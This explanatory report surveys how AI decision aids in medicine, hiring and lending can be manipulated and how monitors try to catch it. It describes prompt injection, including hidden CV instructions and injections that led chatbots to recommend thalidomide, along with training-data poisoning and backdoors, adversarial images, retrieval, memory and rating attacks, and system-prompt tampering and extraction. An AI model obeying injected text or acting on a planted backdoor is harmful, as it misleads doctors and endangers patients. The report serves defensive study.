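# Adversarial manipulation of AI decision aids in high-stakes settings, and the monitors meant to catch it

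## What does it mean to manipulate a decision aid?

An AI decision aid gives a score, ranking or advice to a person who makes the final decision. Doctors, judges, recruiters, lenders and military planners all use such systems. An attacker manipulates the aid by altering its inputs, training data or instructions. This can change the decision without any direct contact with the person, who receives the altered advice from a source they have reason to trust.

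Decision aids differ in what they return. A classifier returns a score, such as how likely a mammogram is to show a tumour. A recommender ranks or picks among options. *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied one for hospital patients with pneumonia. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, gives advice in conversation, as when someone types in their symptoms and asks whether to go to hospital. These kinds overlap (the pneumonia recommender contains a language model), but they fail in different ways. An attack on a chatbot is much harder to measure than an attack on a classifier, because it changes the wording of a paragraph rather than a number.

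A setting is high-stakes when a wrong decision can take away someone's health, liberty or livelihood and is hard to undo. *Position* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025), a paper on attacks against people and AI systems working together, also considers time pressure. People hardly check an aid that sorts their e-mail, because mistakes there matter little. They check financial approvals more closely, so an attacker there has to be subtle. In emergency-room triage a mistake is at least as serious, but the staff may have no time to check and may simply follow the aid. This reasoning, which the paper draws from earlier research on how people rely on AI, implies that the most exposed settings are those with both high stakes and little time.

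### Steering, error and bias

Steering means deliberately moving a decision aid's advice towards an outcome that an attacker wants. Most bad advice has nothing to do with it.

AI decision aids make ordinary errors often enough to hide an attack. *User Beware*, a case series on drug dosing for patients with kidney impairment, put the same questions to six AI systems several times. The recommended daily dose varied between attempts by an average of 469% for ChatGPT and 50% for OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool and the most consistent of the six. *First, Do NOHARM*, a Stanford and Harvard study reported on by PPC Land, tested 31 language models on 100 real primary-care cases and found 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases even for the best models. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes similar inaccuracy and inconsistency when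 members of the public ask for help with medical decisions. None of these errors involved an attacker, so one odd answer is very weak evidence of steering, and a test of steering needs many runs with the planted material and many without it.

Bias is error with a consistent direction. *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* (Becker's Hospital Review) summarises a study in which researchers gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient profiles. The models sometimes changed the triage priority or treatment according to the patient's social background, even though the clinical details were identical. Wanjek (2026) reports in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* that five models favoured familiar drug brands over alternatives with the same active ingredient, although nobody had shown them an advertisement.

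But an attacker can exploit a bias. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) added cues such as a prestigious affiliation or a large sales figure to the options language models chose between. The largest drop in accuracy from the prestige cue was 32.5%, in Gemini 3 Pro. A model is biased if it overrates a real affiliation, and a seller who invents one because models overrate them is steering the model.

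The person using a decision aid can also mislead it. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots spread medical misinformation, Mount Sinai finds* covers a test in which researchers put made-up medical terms in patient scenarios. The chatbots often accepted the terms and described conditions that do not exist. A doctor who misremembers a diagnosis and types it in has misled herself. It would be steering if someone else had put the false diagnosis in the referral letter so that she would paste it in, even though the model would make the same mistake.

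Developers are harder to classify because they shape advice on purpose. According to *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a study of AI advice to patients, the major companies have built caution into their models to limit liability, and they steer the models away from recommending specific treatments. This serves the companies' interests, and it falls outside the definition only because developers are answerable for what the aid advises. An attacker here means someone with no legitimate say over the advice.

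### A labelled drug advertisement

*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes an experiment from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York that is a difficult case for the definition. The researchers gave 12 models the same physician-written cases, either alone or immediately after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. With the advertisement, the advertised drug's share of the choices rose from 35% to 47.6%. It often replaced other drugs that were just as acceptable, and there was no clear rise in unsuitable choices.

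It is unclear whether this counts as steering. Nothing was hidden, and nobody received clearly worse advice. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* (2026), a French summary of the study, reports that the advertisement described the product without asking the model to recommend it. But a company that pays for an advertisement wants its drug chosen, and it has bought space next to the answer, not influence over the answer itself.

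Manipulation also requires intent. Suppose a company writes an advertisement for human readers and the text ends up in the model's input by chance. The resulting shift in the model's output is a side effect, closer to bias. If the company buys the same space because it knows the model will read it, the company is steering the model. The words and the shift are identical in both cases, so a monitor that sees only the text couldn't tell them apart. Evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as the company's contracts or e-mails. The Mount Sinai researchers placed the advertisement themselves, so their figure measures how far such a text can move the models, whatever the motive.

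The case also shows why the definition should not require the advice to be wrong. Mahmud Omar, the study's lead researcher, said in a statement that the influence "could be easy to miss" because the answers still looked medically sound (HealthDay, 2026). *Advertising and large language models* (Crossman, Weng and colleagues, 2026) raises the same worry about patients, since both overt and subtle advertising in a chatbot may influence their choices. A reader who sees a label learns that there is an advertisement, but not that the answer would have been different without it.

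### Why a language model can take orders from a document

Prompt injection is more direct. The attacker adds text or images to a language model's input, and the model treats them as instructions instead of data.

A developer writes instructions, for example to summarise a patient's record for the doctor. The user adds a question, and the software fetches documents such as referral letters and laboratory results, then joins all of this end to end. In the notation of *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), the model computes F(p‖d), where p is the developer's prompt, d is the data and ‖ means that one string follows the other. The model processes the result as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next token until the answer is complete.

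David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it. The line is data, but the model receives it as tokens, just like the recruiter's own instruction, and may follow it.

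Older technologies had this problem and fixed it. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller who whistled the right tone could command the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how a new signalling system in the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel, so whistling no longer worked. Databases suffered from SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a field meant for a name or an address. Programmers learned to pass the command and the value separately, so the database never runs the value as a command. David C doubts that current language models will get an equally complete fix, because instructions and data do not differ at any point inside them. Developers can put tags around the data or label who wrote what. These measures help, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey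 of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that they are not a hard security boundary.

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to measure how well a model separates the two. The test places a harmless extra request once among the instructions and once inside the data. In one item, the model has to judge the mood of a passage about a product launch, and the extra request asks for the name of a group of crows. If the word "murder" appears in the answer, the model has obeyed the request. Among items where the expected word appears when the request is in the instructions, the separation score is the share where the word doesn't appear when the request is in the data. A model that treats both positions alike scores about zero. None of the models tested on the paper's 9,160 items separated instructions from data well.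 Those models are old and newer ones may score better, though the 2026 survey still describes commands and untrusted documents sharing one input.

The same paper gives an example with no attacker. A simulated e-mail assistant, told only to summarise, sends a reply because a colleague's friendly message asked its recipient to confirm. This is an ordinary error, but an attacker using prompt injection exploits the same weakness deliberately.

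The mammogram classifier has no written instructions to override, so an attacker needs another method. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two that also work against language models. In adversarial input, the attacker alters a case in ways a person would hardly notice, while in data poisoning, the attacker plants false material in the data the system learns from.

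### Monitoring layers and their two error rates

A monitor is a component, separate from the decision aid, that watches the aid's inputs, workings, outputs or effects and can flag, block or escalate. A monitoring layer consists of one or more monitors. Goh and colleagues propose a layered defence for hospitals that includes monitors. Software first checks who is asking and how often, then screens the input for known signs of attack. After the model answers, a gate compares any action the model requests in other software with a list of permitted actions. Finally, a clinician or administrator must approve high-impact actions such as changing a record or starting a referral.

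The article is a viewpoint and does not test how much these stages would catch. The later stages are also better suited to systems that act than to systems that only advise. If a decision aid writes a slanted paragraph about which antibiotic to prefer, it requests no action, so there is nothing for the permission gate to block or for a person to approve.

The detection rate is the share of manipulated cases that a monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags. Either rate is of little use alone. For example, a monitor that flags every letter arriving at a clinic has a detection rate of 100%, but also a false-positive rate of 100%. Calculating the share of alarms that are genuine also requires the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are manipulated.

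### From attempt to decision

For an attack to change a decision, five things have to happen:

1. Someone attempts it.
2. The planted material reaches the aid.
3. The advice changes.
4. No monitor stops it.
5. The person acts on the advice.

Fan and colleagues call an attack that fools the model "only halfway successful", since the person may still overrule the advice. To see how often research considers the person, they filtered a public list of 9,275 papers on adversarial attacks by keyword and text similarity, then checked the remainder by hand. They found nine that dealt meaningfully with the human side. The filter may have missed some, but hardly enough to change the conclusion. Most published figures therefore measure an attack's effect on the model's advice but not on the person's decision.

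An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose attackers plant 1,000 doctored referral letters across a group of clinics.

| Step (invented figures) | Letters left | Share of previous step | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers plant a letter | 1,000 | – | 100% |
| The aid reads it | 500 | 50% | 50% |
| The advice changes | 200 | 40% | 20% |
| No monitor flags it | 150 | 75% | 15% |
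| The doctor acts on it | 75 | 50% | 7.5% |

A researcher who feeds letters straight into the aid would report a success rate of 40%, because 200 of the 500 letters it read changed its advice. A hospital that divides altered decisions by attempts would report 7.5%, and both figures are correct. The monitor's detection rate also depends on which letters are counted. The monitor caught 50 of the 200 letters that changed the advice, or 25%, but the other 300 letters the aid read were manipulated too, and the table does not show how many of those were flagged.

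Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce whatever outcome the study counts as success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this rate can depend on the number of tries allowed. Its examples come from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to break its own safety rules. One earlier study had reported 89% for its new method and 31% for a rival, but the new method could pick the best of 392 answers to each harmful request, while the rival had only one. If a single try works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues then put plain requests, with no attack technique, to an older Llama model 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success.

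The right measure of attack success depends on how many tries the attacker gets. A doctor normally reads one answer about each patient, so the single-try success rate matters most. A fraudster who can resubmit a loan application fifty times needs only one approval, so the relevant measure is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

A person or an AI model also has to judge whether each attempt succeeded. In large studies the judge is often a model, with its own detection and false-positive rates. If the true success rate is a, the measured rate will on average be (detection rate × a) + (false-positive rate × (1 − a)). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems on which exactly half of attempts succeed, with a judge that classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured success rate is 46% for the first system, where the judge misses more successes than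 it wrongly reports, and 60% for the second, where false positives outnumber misses.

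## Who would attack, and where can they get in?

Security researchers describe an attack with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can access. One decision aid usually needs several threat models. A candidate who wants a better score from a recruiter's CV-scoring system controls one document and cares about one decision. An employee of the company that sells the system could change every candidate's score without leaving anything unusual in a CV for the recruiter to notice.

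### Attackers and their motives

The person whom the aid judges has the clearest motive to attack it but usually the least access. A loan applicant, for example, can alter only the part of the file that they supply. Sometimes a professional manipulates the input on the person's behalf. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, imagine a doctor who is certain that her patient needs an opioid painkiller but expects the insurer's risk model to refuse it. She could enter billing codes or phrases that an algorithm has picked to secure approval.

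A milder version already happens. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues report that the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse that combination. The site recommended billing for the syndrome's component diseases instead, such as high blood pressure. Every code is true and the patient may benefit, but the doctor has chosen the codes to change the outcome. If the insurer screens claims with software, the doctor is steering that software, whether or not doing so is ethical.

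A supplier wants people it never meets to choose its product again and again. It publishes web pages, leaflets and studies that a language model may read, though it can't edit a patient's file. Drug companies could also gain by manipulating clinical trials. US regulators have shown interest in letting algorithms measure whether a treatment worked. If they allow this, a trial sponsor could slightly alter the images taken after treatment. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018), the preprint behind the 2019 article, cites an estimate of up to $1.67 billion for the median revenue of a cancer drug four years after approval.

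Fraudsters want money, and they already get it from American health care. Finlayson and colleagues' 2019 article values medical fraud at $250 billion. Much of it is mundane, such as upcoding, in which a clinic bills for a more expensive service related to the one it performed. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no advanced attack on a medical model at the time, but they argued from these billing habits that the incentives might already exist. A competitor has roughly the same access as a supplier but wants a rival's product to fall, and might file false complaints to make that happen.

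A hostile state may want a bad decision for its own sake. For example, it may want a military planner to misjudge a threat or a population to distrust a vaccine. It can also wait longer than a fraudster, who needs a return on the effort. A state could plant web pages years before anyone trains a model on them, or place a person inside a supplier.

An insider already has access that other attackers must gain. The insider could be a clerk who maintains a hospital's document library or a contractor who writes examples for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a task. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out that developers often gather such examples from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than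 that of tampering with the public web.

The operator or vendor who writes the aid's standing instructions is harder to classify as an attacker, because it has a legitimate say over the advice. A hospital, for example, may legitimately tell its aid to follow the hospital's own antibiotic guideline. But a vendor exceeds that authority and becomes an attacker if it sells an aid as impartial while taking money from a drug company to make it favour one antibiotic.

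### The NIST taxonomy

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out a common vocabulary for NIST, the US standards agency, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. They classify attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by the type of system and the stage of its life cycle. They don't consider the attacker's identity, so a drug company and a hostile state that edit the same web page for the same effect fall into the same class.

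NIST calls steering an integrity violation. An attacker's other goals are to stop people using the system (availability), to extract information from it (privacy) and to get round its owner's restrictions (misuse). These goals can overlap. For example, NIST lists an injected instruction that forbids a model to use one of its tools as an availability attack. If that tool checks for drug interactions, the attack also changes the advice, because the doctor loses a warning.

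The capabilities matter most for finding entry points:

- Testing data control means that the attacker can alter the cases a finished model receives.
- Training data control means that the attacker can add or change some of the material from which the model learns.
- Resource control means that the attacker can change documents or web pages that a generative model reads while it answers.
- Model control means that the attacker can change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
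- Source code control means that the attacker can change the software around the model, including third-party libraries.
- Query access means only that the attacker can submit inputs and see what comes back.

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker has almost none, and a gray-box attacker has some, such as the model's design but not its parameters. Researchers often test white-box attacks because they show the worst that could happen. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, since an attacker can mount them through the ordinary user interface.

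The taxonomy also divides prompt injection by who does it. In direct injection the attacker is the user, while in indirect injection a third party plants text in something the model will read, and the user is often the victim. A CV with a hidden instruction is indirect injection, because the recruiter is the user and the candidate never uses the system.

### Altered inputs to a classifier

In what NIST calls an evasion attack, an attacker alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. In the best-known medical example, a classifier labeled a photograph of a harmless mole benign with more than 99% confidence. Finlayson and colleagues then changed the pixels by amounts too small to see, and the same classifier labeled the mole malignant with 100% confidence.

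An algorithm computes the change, which looks like random noise. The algorithm works out which way to adjust each pixel to increase the classifier's error, takes a small step in that direction and repeats, keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. Real noise would almost never produce such a pattern, so a classifier can be very accurate on ordinary photographs, including poor-quality ones, and still fail on the altered one.

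Working out the direction of the change requires the model's parameters, which a fraudster would rarely have. But an attacker can compute the change on a similar model instead, because such changes often transfer to the target. In a 2018 preprint, Finlayson and colleagues attacked three classifiers of their own, for eye damage from diabetes, collapsed lungs and skin cancer. Attacks with access to the model's parameters (white-box) and without it (black-box) were both highly successful. They argue that medicine makes transfer easier, because most successful imaging systems adapt one of a few publicly available networks. Medical photographs also follow standard positions and exposures, so the alteration needn't work under different lighting and angles, as it would on a road sign.

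The preprint and the later article explain why a fraudster might add noise to a picture when it is simpler to send in someone else's. Suppose an insurer pays for mole removal only if a classifier flags the mole as suspicious. A dishonest clinic could submit a photograph of another patient's cancer. The insurer could check for this by comparing images, since skin photographs, X-rays and retinal scans are often as distinctive as fingerprints. A clinic that instead added noise to the patient's own photograph would pass that check, because the image would still show the right patient.

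The attacker needs to control one image, record or claim, and the effect lasts for that case only. The altered file is evidence of the attack, but a human reviewer may not be able to use it. Specialists disagree about many borderline images, so an attacker who alters only those leaves no clear mistake to find. Finlayson and colleagues propose that the camera's software compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, at the moment of capture, so that anyone could later check whether the file had changed. But rotating an image to a particular angle can also fool a classifier, and the check would miss a dermatologist who holds the camera at that angle, because the file is original and its hash is valid.

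### Poisoned training data and tampered models

Someone who can edit a web page may be able to alter a model's training data without access to the developer's computers. Vassilev and colleagues note that some publishers distribute a training set as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would come to about 0.27% of a widely used training set.

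Researchers used to state the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safe. An earlier study assumed 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used.

Souly and colleagues, who include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether the number of documents matters instead. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They tried to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger phrase, by mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document consisted of an ordinary passage, the trigger phrase and then gibberish.

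The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The team measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 means noticeably degraded text, and the poisoned models' perplexity increased by more than 200 after the trigger.

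Gibberish would alert any doctor, so this attack falls short of steering. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it before any fine-tuning. In smaller experiments they also made a model switch from English to German, and they used poisoned fine-tuning to make models comply with harmful requests. There too, the outcome depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They did not test whether poisoning could make a model subtly favor one drug.

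In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on patient notes paired with harmful advice. The models gave more harmful advice as the poisoned share of the examples grew, and for some tasks the effect levelled off only when that share reached about 75%.

The two findings can probably both be right. Yang and colleagues wanted bad advice for ordinary patients, so their poisoned examples had to compete with clean ones that taught the opposite answer to the same kind of question. A rare trigger phrase hardly occurs in clean text, so it faces no such competition. On this reading, an attacker needs few documents to make an aid misbehave in response to a trigger phrase, and many more to skew its advice about all patients. Those documents may still be a small share of all training text, since even a tiny share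 can include much of what is written about one uncommon treatment. Goh and colleagues cite a study in which medical misinformation in 0.001% of training tokens made harmful answers more likely.

Poisoning can last as long as the model does. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that commercial models receive, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. Goh and colleagues are more pessimistic. They cite Anthropic research in which backdoors survived the main forms of safety training, though those backdoors did not come from the initial training data.

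Poisoning a model changes its ordinary test scores little. Yang and colleagues compared versions of GPT-4o on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. A version poisoned to discourage vaccination scored 78.9%, against 81.9% for its clean counterpart. A version poisoned to order unnecessary scans scored 81.5%. In Llama 3.3, whose weights the researchers could inspect, more heavily poisoned versions had larger extreme values in the parts that fine-tuning had changed. A hospital could look for this only if it had the weights and a clean model for comparison.

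An attacker can also tamper with the finished model instead of its training data. Goh and colleagues explain that hospitals have a reason to use open models, which they can run on their own computers to keep patient records private. Anyone can download such a model, edit a few facts in its parameters without changing its benchmark scores, and upload it again under a plausible name. When the advice later goes wrong, staff may look for an attack on the running system and miss the earlier tampering. Goh and colleagues want vendors to document where a model came from and every change since, which helps if nobody has falsified the record.

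### Retrieved documents and tools

Many aids look things up before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software splits a library of documents into passages, finds those closest in meaning to the question and adds them to the model's input. An attacker with resource control can plant a passage in the library or on a web page that the aid searches.

The software must then select the passage for the question the attacker cares about, and the passage must change the answer. PoisonedRAG, an early demonstration that Vassilev and colleagues cite, did both and produced chosen answers to chosen questions. The passage doesn't need to contain an instruction. A false statement about a safe dose is enough if the model bases its answer on it, and a filter that looks for commands would miss it.

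A planted passage can influence the aid's answer even when the library is very large. Suppose the library holds a million passages and the aid reads only the five that best match the question. If the planted passage is among those five, only four others can also influence the answer. The attacker has to predict roughly what people will ask, but this is easy for a supplier, who knows which condition its drug treats.

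More recent work examines how well planted text survives processing before it reaches the model. NIST describes automatically generated injection triggers that still work after software has split and filtered the documents. Goh and colleagues (2026) discuss this risk in hospital record systems, where imported clinical notes could carry instructions. NIST also reports that researchers have used indirect injection to make systems summarise sources wrongly, repeat the attacker's information and leave out particular sources.

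Tools give attackers a similar way in. An aid may call a dose calculator or a search engine, and the result is added to the model's input as text. The model may also use a description of each tool to select one. Whoever controls a tool can therefore influence both which tool is selected and the model's output. The aid's developer may have taken the tool from a third party.

The effect lasts as long as the passage stays in the source and the software keeps selecting it. An investigator can find the passage afterwards if the aid logged the text it retrieved. A log of only web addresses is weaker evidence, because the attacker can change the page back.

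### Persistent memory

Some assistants keep notes about a user, such as a specialty or a preferred style of answer, and insert them into later conversations. An attacker who gets one false note into this memory can influence those conversations without the document that planted it. Suppose a doctor asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and an injected instruction on the page makes the assistant record that she prefers one manufacturer's devices. Months later, the note could still affect advice about a different patient.

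The attacker needs either brief use of the person's account or a document that the assistant will read while it can save notes. If users shared a memory, one user could plant a note that steers another. Goh and colleagues recommend that patient-facing chatbots keep a separate memory for each authenticated user. They propose this to protect privacy. It would also stop a false note from spreading to other users, but it would not protect the person whose own memory contains the note.

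The note stays in the product's memory until someone deletes it or the software discards it. It is easy to read if the product displays its memory, but harder to recognise as an attack, because it may look like a preference the user once expressed. Nobody can trace the note to its source unless the software also records which conversation and document produced it.

### Fake ratings in a recommender

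A recommender that ranks clinics, lenders or products by their average rating is open to anyone who can create accounts. Take an item with 100 ratings that average 3.0 out of 5. The ratings add up to 300. Twenty false fives add 100 points, so the new average is 400/120, or 3.33. In general, k false fives raise an item with n ratings and an average of m by

k(5 − m)/(n + k).

The same twenty ratings would raise the average rating of an item with 1,000 ratings by only 0.04, but that of an item with 10 ratings by 1.33. New and obscure items are therefore the easiest to manipulate. A small rise can be enough because people see a ranking. At 3.33, the item overtakes every rival rated between 3.0 and 3.3.

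Many recommenders do not give everyone the same average. They look for users whose past ratings resemble those of the person asking, and predict from those users alone. Engineers call this collaborative filtering. Suppose the system consults the 20 most similar users who have rated the item, and their ratings average 3.0. An attacker creates five accounts that imitate this group's taste in everything else and give the item a five. If they displace five of the 20, and the other 15 still average 3.0, the prediction becomes

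(15 × 3 + 5 × 5)/20 = 3.5.

Five accounts have now done more than 20 did against the plain average. Thousands of honest users may have rated the same item, but they can't dilute the false ratings, because the system does not consult them for this person. (Real systems usually give closer matches more weight, which helps an attacker who imitates well.)

This approach is narrower, because the accounts have little effect on people with other tastes. It also takes more preparation, because the attacker has to know what the target group likes, which public reviews may reveal. The attacker can easily make an account resemble a newcomer with only three or four ratings.

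A treatment recommender that learned from doctors' choices for similar patients would have the same weakness, except that the attacker would add false patient records instead of false accounts. Vassilev and colleagues call the equivalent attack on classifiers subpopulation poisoning. The attacker needs little knowledge of the model, and the number of poisoned examples depends on the size of the targeted group, which may be small. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a mathematical result that limits what any defence can achieve.

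False ratings count until the site removes them, although honest ratings gradually dilute their effect. After another 100 genuine ratings averaging 3.0, the item's average in the first example falls from 3.33 to 3.18. The accounts behind the false ratings leave fairly good evidence in their creation dates, the timing of their ratings and their similarity to one another.

### The standing instructions

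The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions to a language model, such as which guideline to follow and which questions to refuse. Anyone who controls it can steer every answer without tricking the model, because developers train models to follow the operator's instructions.

*Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, an earlier version of the study by Yang and colleagues, discusses products in which a third party writes the prompt and users never see it. An attacker who alters the prompt can change the advice without users noticing. In the 2025 version, the researchers put malicious instructions in the prompt, and most models gave markedly worse advice on vaccines, drugs and tests.

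The operator and the vendor are entitled to the necessary access, and an insider's job may provide it. An outsider would have to break into the system, which NIST treats as an ordinary cybersecurity problem. However, outsiders can sometimes read the prompt. NIST reports that, for certain models, a small fixed set of questions recovered more than 60% of the prompts in some tests. Reading the prompt does not let an attacker change it, but it does show which rules to work around. An auditor could use the same weakness if the vendor refuses to help.

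The effect lasts until someone edits the prompt. A dated history of every version would be an excellent trace, but the operator keeps it. If the operator is also the attacker, an outside auditor must either have a copy the operator cannot rewrite or infer the instructions from many of the AI's answers.

### The explanation shown to the user

Many aids show a reason with their advice, such as a heat map over an X-ray, a list of factors behind a credit score, or a paragraph with sources. An attacker may want to change the reason so that bad advice passes a check.

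An attacker who can change a language model's recommendation may need no extra access to change its explanation too. The model writes both, so a planted document that changes the recommendation can also supply the argument for it. A careful doctor who opens the cited sources may discover a false summary. She is less likely to notice that the aid left out a source, because she has nothing to compare the list with.

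The heat map or list of factors that explains a classifier's output often comes from separate software. The supplier of that software could leave out a factor that a regulator would object to, and the score would stay the same. A tester can look for this by changing the stated factors one at a time. If a lender's aid names income as the main reason for a refusal, raising the income in an otherwise identical application should usually improve the score. If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong, although the test can't show whether it was deliberately falsified or produced by a poor explanation method.

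### The entry points compared

| Entry point | Who is best placed | Access needed | How long the effect lasts | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered input to a classifier | The person being judged, or a clinic making a claim | One image, record or claim | That case | The altered file; a hash from the moment of capture exposes later changes |
| Poisoned training data | A hostile state, a supplier, a contractor | Web pages or examples that the developer will collect | Possibly the life of the model | The documents, if the developer kept them; test scores barely change |
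| Tampered model | A vendor, or anyone who redistributes open models | The model's parameters and a way to distribute the copy | Until the hospital or firm replaces the model | Differences from the original file |
| Retrieved document or tool | A supplier, a competitor, an insider | A source that the aid reads, or a tool that it calls | While the aid keeps using the source or tool | Logs of the retrieved text and tool results |
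| Persistent memory | A supplier, or someone with use of the account | A document the assistant reads while it can save notes, or the account itself | Until someone deletes the note | The note, often without its origin |
| Fake ratings | A supplier, a competitor | Several accounts | Until removal, with gradual dilution | Account dates, timing and similar profiles |
| Standing instructions | The operator, the vendor, an insider | Permission to edit the system prompt | Until the next edit | Version history, which the operator controls |
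| Explanation shown to the user | The vendor, or anyone who can already steer a language model | The explanation software, or any route into the model | As long as the underlying change | A mismatch between the stated reasons and the aid's behaviour in tests |

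## How often do medical models give in under test?

In tests on models from 2024 and 2025, chatbots usually recommended a dangerous treatment when an attacker could edit what the patient typed. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) describes 216 simulated consultations between a patient and a commercial language model. In half of them, software added a prompt injection to the patient's message. The model made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of those 108 consultations (94.4%), compared with 4 of the 108 without an injection.

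### Altered consultations

The team wrote 12 scenarios, which ranged from red ginseng for diabetes to thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. They ran each scenario three times on each of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all small, cheap models. Each consultation had six turns. The injection arrived in the third turn, when the patient asked for treatment, and the team judged whether the attack had succeeded by the model's recommendation in the fourth. For the less dangerous products, the injected text tied the product to the patient's own circumstances. For the most dangerous drugs, it contained invented meta-analyses or guideline excerpts.

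GPT-4o-mini and Gemini each gave in all 36 times, and Claude 30 times out of 36. Claude refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts, and its other three refusals concerned an opioid for a cough. The patient asked about safety in the fifth turn, but the models repeated the unsafe recommendation in the sixth turn in 75 of the 108 consultations. Claude repeated it least often, in 14 of 36.

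The paper reports 33 successes out of 36 in the most harmful scenarios and 42 out of 45 at the next level down, but these figures seem to be swapped. The paper lists five scenarios at the top level, which makes 45 trials with three runs per scenario on each of three models. The six failures are also consistent with a swap, since three involved thalidomide (top level) and three involved opioids for coughs (the level below). The rate for the most harmful scenarios should therefore be 42 of 45, or 93.3%, instead of the published 91.7%. The difference hardly matters for the conclusion, but the 33 of 36 appears in the abstract and people will quote it.

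In October 2025 the researchers repeated the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models. This time malicious code in the patient's browser added the instruction to the first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in five runs out of five, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four out of five. None of the three recommended it without the injection. Their makers have since released newer models.

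With only five runs, the gap between 100% and 80% is a single answer, and a model that gave in half the time would still fail all five runs about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). The follow-up therefore shows that the attack works on flagship models, but five runs are too few to rank them. It also doesn't show that Claude got worse between Haiku and Sonnet, because the attack had changed as well. GPT-5 and Gemini referred to the injected material in their first answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 first did so in its second or third, so anyone who checked only its first answer would have seen nothing wrong.

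### Attack success and clinical harm

A successful attack often does not produce a harmful answer. It does when a model recommends thalidomide to a pregnant patient, which puts her in danger. But in the separation test by Zverev and colleagues, a model that gives the word for a group of crows has obeyed a planted request without hurting anyone. A model can also obey an instruction to favour one study over another and still give the patient acceptable advice.

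*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), a benchmark for medical prompt injection, grades the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. It counts an attack as successful if the answer scores 2 or higher, and counts the harm as severe from 3. The success rate alone therefore doesn't show how many answers were severely harmful. Neither measure records whether the model obeyed the injected instruction.

Researchers tested 13 open models without any defence and then with four simple ones. Without a defence, direct injection led to severe harm in 64% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Indirect injection, which placed the attacker's instruction in a document such as a false guideline update, reached severity 2 in 53% to 92% of cases but severe harm in only 2% to 64%.

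Three of the models had the same success rate under indirect injection, 59.4%, but their rates of severe harm were 1.6% for Qwen-2.5-32B, 37.5% for Llama-3.1-70B and 39.1% for BioMistral-7B. A hospital that compared only the success rates would consider the three equally safe. According to Lee, Jang and Choi, many of the moderate failures under indirect injection concern how an answer frames or cites the evidence, while the severe ones more often contain guidance someone could act on.

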